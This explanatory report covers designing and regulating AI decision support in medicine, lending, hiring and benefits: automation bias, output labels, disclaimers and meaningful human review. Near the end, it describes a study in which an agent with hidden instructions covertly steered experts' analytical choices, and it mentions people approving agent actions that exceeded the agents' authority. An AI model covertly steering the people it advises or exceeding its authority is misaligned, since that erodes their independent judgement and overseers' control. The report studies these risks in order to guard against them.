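The argument for the change is that a longer list does not always give a doctor a real choice. If a guideline clearly favours one drug, a maker under the 2022 rule might have had to list inferior drugs as well to keep its product unregulated. Critics called this choice artificial, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). A doctor who receives a single recommendation must still decide whether it suits the patient, as National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026) notes.

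Opponents worry about who decides that only one option is appropriate. The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so the maker is the first to judge, and a product that gives confident answers may sell better than one that gives tentative answers. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) argues that recommendations can seem more objective than the evidence justifies, while doctors remain liable for following them. Gonzalez and Newberger consider some of the earlier regulation too cautious, but they also see a risk to patients if makers have not properly validated their risk scores.

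The number of options probably affects a doctor's independence less than this dispute implies. The 2022 rule allowed ranked lists, but a busy doctor could take the first item. A single recommendation that explains why the alternatives are unsuitable may well be easier to challenge than five drug names with no reasons. The more serious consequence is that more products can reach clinics without an FDA review. Their makers should still describe their validation studies to users, but the FDA does not check those studies before the products are sold.

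In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) expect this to include many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories. They want trials of how such tools should pass information to doctors, for example whether to list every plausible diagnosis or only the most likely. A list that is too short may omit the right diagnosis, while a long one may lead to unnecessary tests. Neither the 2022 rule nor the new one establishes which is better for patients.

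### The dispute over automation bias

The FDA regulates software for urgent decisions partly because it believes automation bias grows when people have no time to consider other information. Its guidance cites one source for this, a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support, published by an aerospace institute. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the paper predates widespread smartphone use and that doctors routinely make urgent decisions. RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* reports that the CDS Coalition's petition went further, accusing the agency of trying to regulate clinical practice, which is outside its powers.

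One old paper from another field is weak support for a rule that covers all urgent clinical software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites newer evidence of automation bias itself, a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong answers swayed doctors' diagnoses. But that result does not show that urgency makes the bias worse, which is the claim the FDA needs to support.

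The FDA's simpler argument is that a doctor who has to act before reading the reasons for a recommendation can't review them, however sceptical the doctor is. Under the rule, hospitals can still use urgent software, such as a sepsis alarm, if the FDA has cleared it. Outside testing matters more when the user has no time to check.

### Designing advice on loans, jobs and benefits

The FDA's test does not apply to lenders, employers or benefits offices. Its limits on images and signals would make little sense for them, but its requirements for a real recommendation and a reviewable basis carry over well. Those two requirements affect five design choices.

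A lending product can show a loan officer several workable outcomes, such as approving the loan, offering a smaller one, asking for a recent payslip or refusing. If the lender's rules leave only one outcome, the product should show that outcome and the rule that excludes the others, instead of padding the screen with options the officer cannot choose.

**Defaults.** Suppose a hiring system recommends rejecting a candidate. The recruiter's screen opens with "reject" already selected, and choosing "interview" requires a written explanation. The recruiter officially decides, but overriding the recommendation takes five minutes instead of one click. The screen should open with nothing selected and require the same amount of explanation for either choice. For close cases, the recruiter could record a view before seeing the recommendation.

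Caseworkers need time to think about each case. If a benefits file takes 12 minutes to read, a caseworker can read 35 in a seven-hour day. An office that expects 80 decisions leaves about five minutes for each, so caseworkers will leave much of each file unread. The office should base the caseload on reading time, not on how fast the software produces recommendations. Inexperienced staff will need longer. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), an account of the FDA's newer proposals, makes a similar point about patients, who may not know enough to recognise an error.

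**Visible reasons.** A loan officer needs to see the income figure the software used, where it came from, how much it lowered the score and what information was missing. Knowing that the lender trained its model on 100,000 past loans is no more useful than the information in the FDA's mammogram example. In Robodebt, an officer could have seen what to check if the screen had marked each fortnight's income as "estimated from an annual total".

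**No automatic execution.** The software may draft a refusal letter, but a person should approve and send it. The FDA drew a similar distinction in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA paper's four levels of activity: informing without directing, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision and acting fully autonomously. Risk rises with each level and with the harm a wrong output could do. The FDA paper is not policy, and comments on it closed on 19 October.

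These choices can conflict. Detailed reasons take longer to read, so if a lender adds them without reducing the caseload, its officers may scrutinize recommendations less. The FDA suggests usability testing in some cases, and a lender could test its software by asking a few officers to explain, from the screen alone, why it recommended a refusal.

### How advice turns into a decision

The FDA's criteria mostly concern what a maker intends its software to do, but an organisation may use the software differently. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies the same difficulty in European law, which uses a product's intended purpose to determine whether it informs a decision or drives it, although the product's actual influence depends on how people behave.

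NarxCare, a US product that gives clinicians a risk score for opioid patients, may be an example. According to *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, it has avoided FDA review because it does not explicitly recommend treatment, yet reports are growing of patients being refused pain relief because of its flags. Such reports can't show how often this happens or whether a doctor would have refused anyway. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* advises treating a score as a medical device if it works in practice as a "do not prescribe" gate, unless the manufacturer makes it transparent, reviewable and non-directive.

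An advisory product can start making decisions in practice without anyone choosing to automate them. Suppose a lender buys software that gives loan officers a score for each application and the reasons for it, and each officer handles 30 applications a day. In March the maker replaces the language model, and the new version adds the words "recommend refusal" to low scores. In June the lender's IT staff connect the score to the application queue, so that applications scoring below 40 wait until last and expire after 30 days. In September two officers leave, and the others each handle 70 applications a day. The contract still describes the software as advisory, but the lender now refuses some people without opening their files, and officers refuse others after a glance at the score.

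| Cause of drift | What changes | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Update | The software recommends more firmly, or recommends different outcomes | Staff decisions move with the recommendations although the cases are similar |
| Integration | Another system filters, delays or acts on the output | Cases end with no record that anyone opened the file |
| Workload | Staff have less time for each case | Decisions take less time than reading the file, and staff copy the software's reasons |

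Updates are hard to follow when the maker has built its product on another company's model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked how device makers should detect and respond to such changes, for example through contracts or technical controls. A lender can ask its supplier for notice of every model change and the right to delay it. Notice will not catch every problem because, as Lenz notes, performance can also drift without any distinct change to the product. Changes to the screen also matter. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among trained pilots, and recommends consistent design in systems likely to be upgraded.

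A more deliberate change is to stop showing people every case and send them only the ones the software flags as difficult. Goodman and Morgan compare the supervisor in such a system to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. They argue that AI is much worse at flagging its own uncertainty than at solving hard cases, so some of the cases that most need a person may never reach one. When the software settles a case alone, the decision is fully automated, even if the product is still called decision support.

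High agreement between staff and software is only weak evidence that staff are deferring to it, because the software may be right. An update provides a better test. Suppose a lender's software recommended refusing 20% of applicants before a March update and 30% afterwards, while officers refused 19% before and 29% afterwards. If the applicants and the lending policy stayed much the same, the officers probably followed the software instead of applying their own standard. The new version may also have found problems that the old one missed, so a manager should read a sample of the additional refusals before concluding that they did.

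If officers can't decide any applications while the software is down, they may no longer have the information or skill to disagree with it. Once the lender finds such signs, it can undo the update, disconnect the score from the queue or reduce the caseload. If it prefers to keep the faster process, it should treat the refusals as automated decisions and follow the rules that apply to them. In the EU, the score itself may already count as the decision, as in the SCHUFA case.

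## Stating what an output claims and labelling it

A loan officer can't judge a score without knowing what it measures. A score of 38 might be a forecast of missed payments, a rank among this month's applicants or an estimate of the lender's profit. The lender and its supplier should agree on a claim boundary, which defines what an output may be taken to show, for which cases and on what evidence. An output label beside each result then gives the points that matter for that case.

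### Setting the boundary of a claim

The table sets out the five parts of a claim boundary, with examples for an invented lender's software.

| Part | What to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What does the output estimate, and over what period? | The chance that a borrower misses three or more monthly payments within a year |
| Cases and inputs | On which people and data has someone tested it? | Employees borrowing 2,000 to 20,000, with income records for at least nine of the last twelve months |
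| Performance | What did the test show? | Of 1,500 borrowers with an estimate of about 12%, 183 (12.2%) missed three payments |
| Excluded uses | What might someone wrongly use it for? | Self-employed applicants, mortgages, setting interest rates, detecting fraud |
| Expiry | When does the claim lapse? | On 30 June 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes the model or the lender changes whom it lends to |

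The stated question should cover only what the test measured. This test counted missed payments, so it does not show whether borrowers could afford their loans. Some may have kept up their payments by falling behind on rent.

The test also covers only people who received a loan. If the lender starts lending to people it used to refuse, it will be using the software on untested cases. The claim therefore lapses when the lending policy changes, even if the software stays the same.

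Useless software can still have a high accuracy figure. If 5% of borrowers miss three payments, software that predicts nobody will miss three is right 95% of the time. The example instead compares an estimate with what happened to the borrowers who were given that estimate. The lender should ask for the same comparison for each large group of applicants, since software can overestimate the risk for one group and underestimate it for another while the average looks right.

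### "High risk", "12%" and "refuse"

Suppose a surgeon is considering an operation, and the software can present the same result in three ways: "high risk", "12% estimated risk of death within a year in patients like those studied", or "refuse". Only the percentage is a claim that can be checked later. It also lets the surgeon compare options. If similar patients have a 40% risk without the operation, 12% is a good reason to operate, but if they have a 3% risk without it, 12% is a good reason not to. The surgeon couldn't make this comparison from "high risk" alone, or see from "refuse" how the software reached that decision.

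Categories can also exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. In Kentucky, judges deciding on bail used to see whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk of misconduct before trial, but not the score behind the category. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that scores ran from 0 to 24 and that "high" began at 14. Judges therefore saw the same word for a 14 and a 24, but different words for a 13 and a 14.

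In June 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright measured the effect by comparing defendants just below the cut-off for high risk, for whom judges now received this recommendation, with those just above it. Lenient decisions rose by 30% to 40% for marginal cases, although the method of assessing risk had not changed. Albright attributes the rise to judges being able to share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime.

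A recommendation can also pass on a model's bias. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to choose between medical help and the police for men in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, neither group called the police more often for Black or Muslim men. Some participants saw advice from a model deliberately biased against these men. When the advice was a recommendation to call either medical help or the police, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men. Clinicians showed no such difference when the model only flagged "risk of violence".

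Flags had a drawback when the model was unbiased. Clinicians followed them less strongly than recommendations, and the other participants showed no clear sign of following the flags at all. An organisation with good reason to trust a recommendation may lose some of the benefit by softening it.

*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on decision support, argues that any recommendation presupposes a value judgement, whereas a description leaves that judgement to a person. It adds that descriptions are not neutral either. A lender that predicts missed payments instead of hardship, for example, has chosen whose losses to count. If the lender wants officers to refuse applicants above a certain risk, it can show that policy on a separate line, labelled as an instruction from managers. Officers can then disagree with the estimate, the policy or both.

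### An output label, field by field

Suppose a hospital porter applies to the lender for 8,000 to replace a car. A good label might look like this.

| Field | What it should contain | Label for this application |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The estimate, worded as in the test | 12% estimated risk of missing three payments within a year, in borrowers like those studied |
| Status | Draft or reviewed; if reviewed, who checked what | Draft; nobody has reviewed it |
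| System | Name, version and date | Loan risk model 4.2, 3 December 2026 |
| Basis | The facts that mattered most, with their sources | Existing debts of 11,400 raised the risk (credit file); six years in the same job lowered it (employer's letter) |
| Missing inputs | What the software lacked, and what it used instead | No payslips for August and September; the software used the average of the other ten months |
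| Uncertainty | How far the result could be off, and why | The rate for similar borrowers is probably between 10.5% and 13.9%; with no income in the missing months, this applicant's estimate would be 19% |
| Excluded uses | What the result does not support | Do not use it to set the interest rate or to judge honesty |
| Who must decide | The role, and anything that person must do first | A loan officer with authority to approve 8,000, after asking for the two payslips |

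The same output could instead carry this label:

> AI credit assessment: HIGH RISK. Recommendation: refuse. Confidence: 94%. AI can make mistakes, so please check this result.

The officer can't tell what the risk is, what "94%" measures or that the software estimated two months of income. The last sentence calls for a check without specifying what to check. The good label makes the missing payslips easy to see, and the officer can settle the main doubt with one phone call.

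The status should change to "reviewed" only when the officer records what they checked, because an officer can open a file without reviewing it. If an applicant has income records for only eight months, the case falls outside the claim boundary. The software should display that fact instead of the percentage, because an officer who sees a percentage will probably use it.

Eight fields are a lot to read on every application. The system and the excluded uses rarely change, so they can go behind a link, while the missing inputs and the uncertainty should be at the top. The lender should also store the fields as data attached to the score. Otherwise the label is lost when another program uses the score, for example to set an interest rate.

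### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to supply much of this information, though in the instructions for use and not on each output. Most systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must include:

- the system's intended purpose
- its tested accuracy, and any circumstances that could affect it
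- foreseeable uses and misuses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups, and what input data it needs
- changes that the maker planned when it first assessed the system
- the measures for human oversight, including help with interpreting outputs
- its expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs

These items cover most of a claim boundary, and the FDA recommends similar information for clinical software. But Article 13 does not require an expiry date for the accuracy claim. The instructions also go to the organisation that uses the system, where they may stay with the purchasing department. A loan officer may see the relevant parts only if the lender puts them on the label.

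Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, a lender can demand the same information in its contract with the supplier.

The Act's better-known labels instead identify content as AI-made, under Article 50, which has been in force since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page explains that makers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and add machine-readable marks to the content it generates. Organisations must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it or has editorial control. Ropes & Gray's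 *You talkin to me* notes that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

An officer who knows that software wrote a loan summary still does not know whether the income figure is right. Knowing the source may not even make readers more careful. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), people read a misleading article about economics attributed to either a human author or ChatGPT. The article influenced their reasoning about equally in both cases.

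### Enforcement against overstated claims

US authorities have acted against companies that claimed more than they could support. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC (Federal Trade Commission), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check its quality. The final order, approved in January 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay may still sell the service, but it can't advertise that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

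DoNotPay allegedly did no testing. In a Texas case, the state doubted the error rates that Pieces Technologies gave for its software, which summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement by the software.

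The two rates are numerically the same, and neither is much use to a hospital without a unit and a definition of "critical" or "severe". If the rate is per fact and a note contains 50 facts, one error per 100,000 facts means one faulty note in 2,000. If the rate is per note, it means one faulty note in 100,000.

The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate". A September 2024 settlement requires Pieces to explain what any such measure means or have an independent auditor substantiate it, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. For five years, Pieces must also tell customers about its training data and the product's purpose, limitations and possible misuses, HIPAA Journal reports. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, so the settlement does not establish that the rates were false. But its terms closely resemble a claim boundary, and any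 supplier could meet them voluntarily by publishing the test behind each advertised number.

### Do labels improve decisions?

The most encouraging evidence comes from a randomised trial with 72 physicians, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The physicians, all trained in using AI, assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal.

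Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be very small or quite large. Because physicians saw the benchmark figure and the signals together, we can't tell from the trial which of them helped. Half the recommendations were wrong, probably far more than in a working clinic. If errors are rare, physicians may come to trust a green light and stop checking.

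The case ratings were the average of ratings by three language models from different families, not ChatGPT's stated confidence. That choice was sensible. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested models with misleading hints attributed to an authority, and found no significant difference in stated confidence between their right and wrong answers. A lender should therefore check how often a model's "94%" answers are right before putting that figure on the label. It should check the coloured signals in the same way, because independent models can make the same mistake.

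Other experiments show that a label can change how much people rely on software without helping them spot its errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which people accepted fewer answers when the wording was hedged but were no more accurate. It also cites an experiment in which whether people accepted advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the software's stated confidence. A label that shows the software's recent accuracy may therefore be more useful than one that uses words such as "possibly".

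Extra detail can instead lead people to follow a model more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from a model that combined several kinds of data. People who saw only its overall advice responded correctly in 61.8% of trials, by following good advice or overriding bad advice. Those who also saw separate advice for each kind of data, with explanations, did so in 66.9%. They improved because they followed the model more often, not because they were better at telling good advice from bad. The model was right in 75% of trials, so people who always followed it would have done better than either group.

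Detail can still help if it gives the reader something to check. In an experiment with 101 radiologists, described in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning improved diagnoses most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but citations also raised trust when the sources gave weak support. On a loan label, the basis field should therefore link to the payslip itself, so the officer can compare the figures.

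### Disclaimers

There is less evidence for general disclaimers than for labels about a particular case. In one of their two experiments, Spearing and colleagues followed the misleading article with ChatGPT's disclaimer: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The disclaimer had no measurable effect on how much people relied on the article. A longer warning about AI's faults lowered their trust in AI generally, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

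In the other experiment, people read the article and then a correction, which summarised the main criticisms and stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. The correction reduced the article's influence, and the correction and general warning together left no detectable influence. The correction resembles the "missing inputs" field because both identify a problem with the particular output. The comparison is loose, since the participants were members of the public reading about economics.

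In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 invented chatbot answers to health questions. Disclaimers had mixed effects and did not consistently make people more willing to seek a second opinion. Depending on the answer, between 11% and 36% of participants judged an inaccurate answer to be accurate. The survey is exploratory because it did not vary disclaimers independently of the answers' tone and accuracy.

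Language models now include medical disclaimers much less often than they used to. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 for *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Only one model represented 2022, but the share also fell in each later year. For questions about medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

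The study counted statements that the model was not a qualified professional, but not advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) counted that advice and found that 97% of 908 answers from four models told the user to consult a professional. The models gave more urgent advice in more urgent cases. Both studies tested GPT-4o and Grok 3, so models seem to have stopped saying that they are not qualified professionals while still referring people to doctors. However, Reis selected questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms, who are especially likely to need a referral, and newer models may behave differently.

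Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Research on general warnings gives little reason to expect a standard disclaimer to help much, but adapting the message seems worthwhile. Someone with chest pain can act on "call an ambulance now" more easily than on "I am not a doctor".

### When a disclaimer only shifts blame

A disclaimer can reduce errors only if its reader can do what it requires. Suppose a benefits office adds a line to every recommendation: "Advisory only. The caseworker is responsible for verifying all information." Caseworkers have five minutes per claim and no access to employers' records. The line does not help them find a wrong income figure, but it lets the office blame them when a claimant wrongly loses a benefit.

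A recommendation can instead shift blame away from the person making the decision, as Albright suggests it did for Kentucky's judges. If the benefits office's screen shows both "refuse" and "advisory only", the caseworker can blame the recommendation and the supplier can cite the disclaimer, but neither response helps the claimant.

A general warning is also a poor substitute for a specific one. If the supplier knows that its software underestimates the income of seasonal workers, a warning that "results may contain errors" leaves out what the caseworker most needs to know. The supplier should correct the fault, exclude seasonal workers or flag each of their cases. Small print that requires a full review of every case is no better if the supplier sold the software by promising decisions in seconds.

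If the office can't give anyone the means to do the check, it should stop using the software for those claims or treat the outcomes as automated decisions.

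## Making human review count

An office that gives its caseworkers the means to check a recommendation must also decide what counts as a check. The ICO's draft guidance lists five conditions that a person's involvement should meet to be meaningful under UK law. The table applies them to a fictional recruiter whose software scores job applications.

| Condition | The recruiter meets it | The recruiter does not |
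|---|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Reads the application before the rejection goes out | Reads a list of yesterday's rejections |
| Can influence the outcome | Can move the applicant to the interview list | Can only add a comment to the file |
| Has discretion and authority to alter the decision | Can disagree with the score on the merits | May depart from the score only if there is a technical fault |
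| Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Knows that the software scores career breaks badly | Knows only that "AI can make mistakes" |
| Takes the relevant data and factors into account | Reads the CV and the applicant's answers | Sees a name and a score |

The recruiter should meet these conditions for every applicant, so spot checks are not enough, though they can still reveal faults in the software.

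The person must also act before the organisation applies the decision to someone, so overturning an applicant's rejection afterwards doesn't count. Entering the data that the software evaluates doesn't count either. The ICO also warns that complex profiling can be hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge, and it wants organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

The conditions concern the reviewer's position more than the results of the review. A recruiter could meet all five and still miss most of the software's errors. The list also leaves out time, although nobody can take a CV into account without enough time to read it.

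### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

From December 2027 at the earliest, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The maker must build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
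- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not generally require a person to assess each case. Suppose a bank's software refuses loans on its own while two trained employees watch the refusal rate and can switch the software off. The bank may satisfy Article 14, but every refusal is still fully automated and so subject to Article 22 of the GDPR. The two laws cover different risks. The employees would notice if refusals doubled overnight, but they would not notice that one applicant's income was wrong unless they read the file.

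Article 14 also relies heavily on the maker, who can add an override button but can't control how many cases an employer gives each employee.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

*Recruitment rewired*, by the regulator ICO, found that many employers probably make solely automated recruitment decisions. It draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026.

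According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, many organisations described their software as decision support, but the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement. Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no* notes that human involvement was particularly limited in shortlisting.

Suppose software ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter carefully reads the top 100. The recruiter has made real decisions about those 100, but nobody has assessed the other 900. Reading the rest would take another 60 hours at four minutes each. The employer can pay for those hours, or it can accept that the rejections are automated and provide the safeguards in the UK's Articles 22A to 22D. Asking the recruiter to click "confirm" on a list of 900 names would provide neither a real review nor those safeguards.

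The ICO also found some good practice, such as showing hiring managers only relevant information about candidates, which may reduce bias. Hiding a candidate's age or photograph removes a source of prejudice, but managers still need to see the candidate's answers to check the score.

This was not an audit of a representative sample, so it can't show what share of UK employers have the problem. The problem may be more common among other employers, because those willing to talk to a regulator are perhaps more careful than most.

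### Trained physicians and wrong advice

Even a reviewer who meets every legal condition can be misled. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual reference sources.

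Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
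|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The average of 73.3% includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If physicians in that group did as well on those cases as the others did, they scored only about 62% on the three cases in which the advice contained errors.

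The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the wrong advice made physicians do worse than they would have alone. If unaided physicians would also have scored 62% on those three cases, the errors only deprived them of good advice, but if they would have scored 80%, the errors lowered their score by 18 points. The trial's paper attributes the drop to automation bias, but the comparison can't distinguish that from the loss of good advice.

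The trial also can't show whether partly wrong advice is better than none, because sound advice on the other three cases may have made up for the errors. Every participant had 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether training helped, only that it didn't fully protect physicians from errors in the advice. A 2026 trial of warning signals, in which half the recommendations were also wrong, suggests that such signals may recover some of the loss.

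### When experts adopt an agent's preference

Unlike the physicians' cases, many decisions have no right answer, and in those cases a reviewer may adopt the software's preference without making any mistake that a colleague could find. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe the trial behind the 86% figure in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

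The participants were 50 people experienced in causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate what a programme has caused. Each had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory service for farms. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four choices they had to make on the way:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
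- which of two statistical methods to use to compare farms
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- whether to weight farms equally or by production

Both options were defensible each time. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and it had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data. Nobody guessed that its preferences had been assigned.

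*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent's preference had a very large effect on these four choices. About 86% of participants chose an option when the agent favoured it, compared with about 14% when it favoured the alternative. When the agent disagreed with a position participants had already taken, they switched in 60% of cases.

The 86% excludes the final recommendation to the cooperative. The agent's preference about that recommendation had a 17-point effect, which was not statistically significant. But its four earlier preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The participants may have made the final decision freely, but they based it on an analysis that the agent had largely shaped.

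Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Professionals misjudged outside influence long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. Estate agents followed the prices as much as students did, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. So an organisation can't find out how independent its reviewers are by asking them.

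These results need some care because the agent had instructions to take sides, the data were synthetic, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Neither option was wrong, so 86% is not an error rate. The agent also brought large benefits. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, with median times of 90 and 65 minutes.

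Agents also favour some options without hidden instructions. In a separate check, an agent that nobody had told to take sides picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If every government department used that agent, they might all reach the same conclusion and mistake it for independent agreement. An organisation can partly avoid this by making choices such as what to measure, and recording its reasons, before anyone uses the software.

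### Green's critique and the 2024 meta-analysis

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. Such policies can make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off its results. Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public should be able to review that case.

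The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias and requires overseers to have competence and authority. The ICO's draft test is more specific, but neither requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors.

Later experiments have mostly supported Green's doubts. Testers of Claude Code missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who saw permission requests approved between 40% and 67% of the actions in which an agent exceeded its authority, depending on how the system chose what to ask.

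*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had other information, including what the caller had told them. The study was not a randomised trial, but it suggests that Green's conclusion is too broad to cover reviewers who have their own evidence.

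*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working without it. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). These losses were in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

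An organisation that is free to automate a decision should ask whether adding a reviewer gives better results than the software alone. If the law reserves the decision for a person, the organisation should ask whether the software helps that person decide better, which it did on average in the experiments. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they may overstate what a reviewer adds to current software.

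### Judging before seeing the advice

If reviewers record their own view before the software shows its recommendation, the recommendation can't shape that first view. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, along with two similar measures: making people wait for the advice and showing it only on request. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People disliked the most effective designs most, so an organisation that chooses software by user satisfaction may reject the most effective ones.

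Making people commit to a view first can also make them stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional view before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

In the trial with the farming cooperative, people who had taken a position often dropped it when the agent argued against them, which suggests the opposite weakness. Recording a reviewer's first view is therefore useful mainly because it shows where the reviewer and the system disagree. The system should keep that view, and if it differs from the recommendation, the reviewer should go back to the file to find out why.

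### Combining independent judgements

Alternatively, an organisation can send a case to a second person when the first person's decision differs from the software's recommendation. Suppose the home insurer's software gets 4% of 10,000 claims wrong, and handlers who haven't seen its recommendations get 6% wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the decisions differ on 952 claims and are both wrong on 24. A second handler decides the 952 disputed claims and gets 6% of them wrong, about 57. This leaves about 81 errors, compared with 400 if the software decides alone.

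In practice the result will be worse, because a confusing claim is likely to mislead everyone who reads it. The gain disappears if handlers see the recommendation first and copy it, because the 400 errors then never show up as disagreements. The method also requires handlers to read every claim in full.

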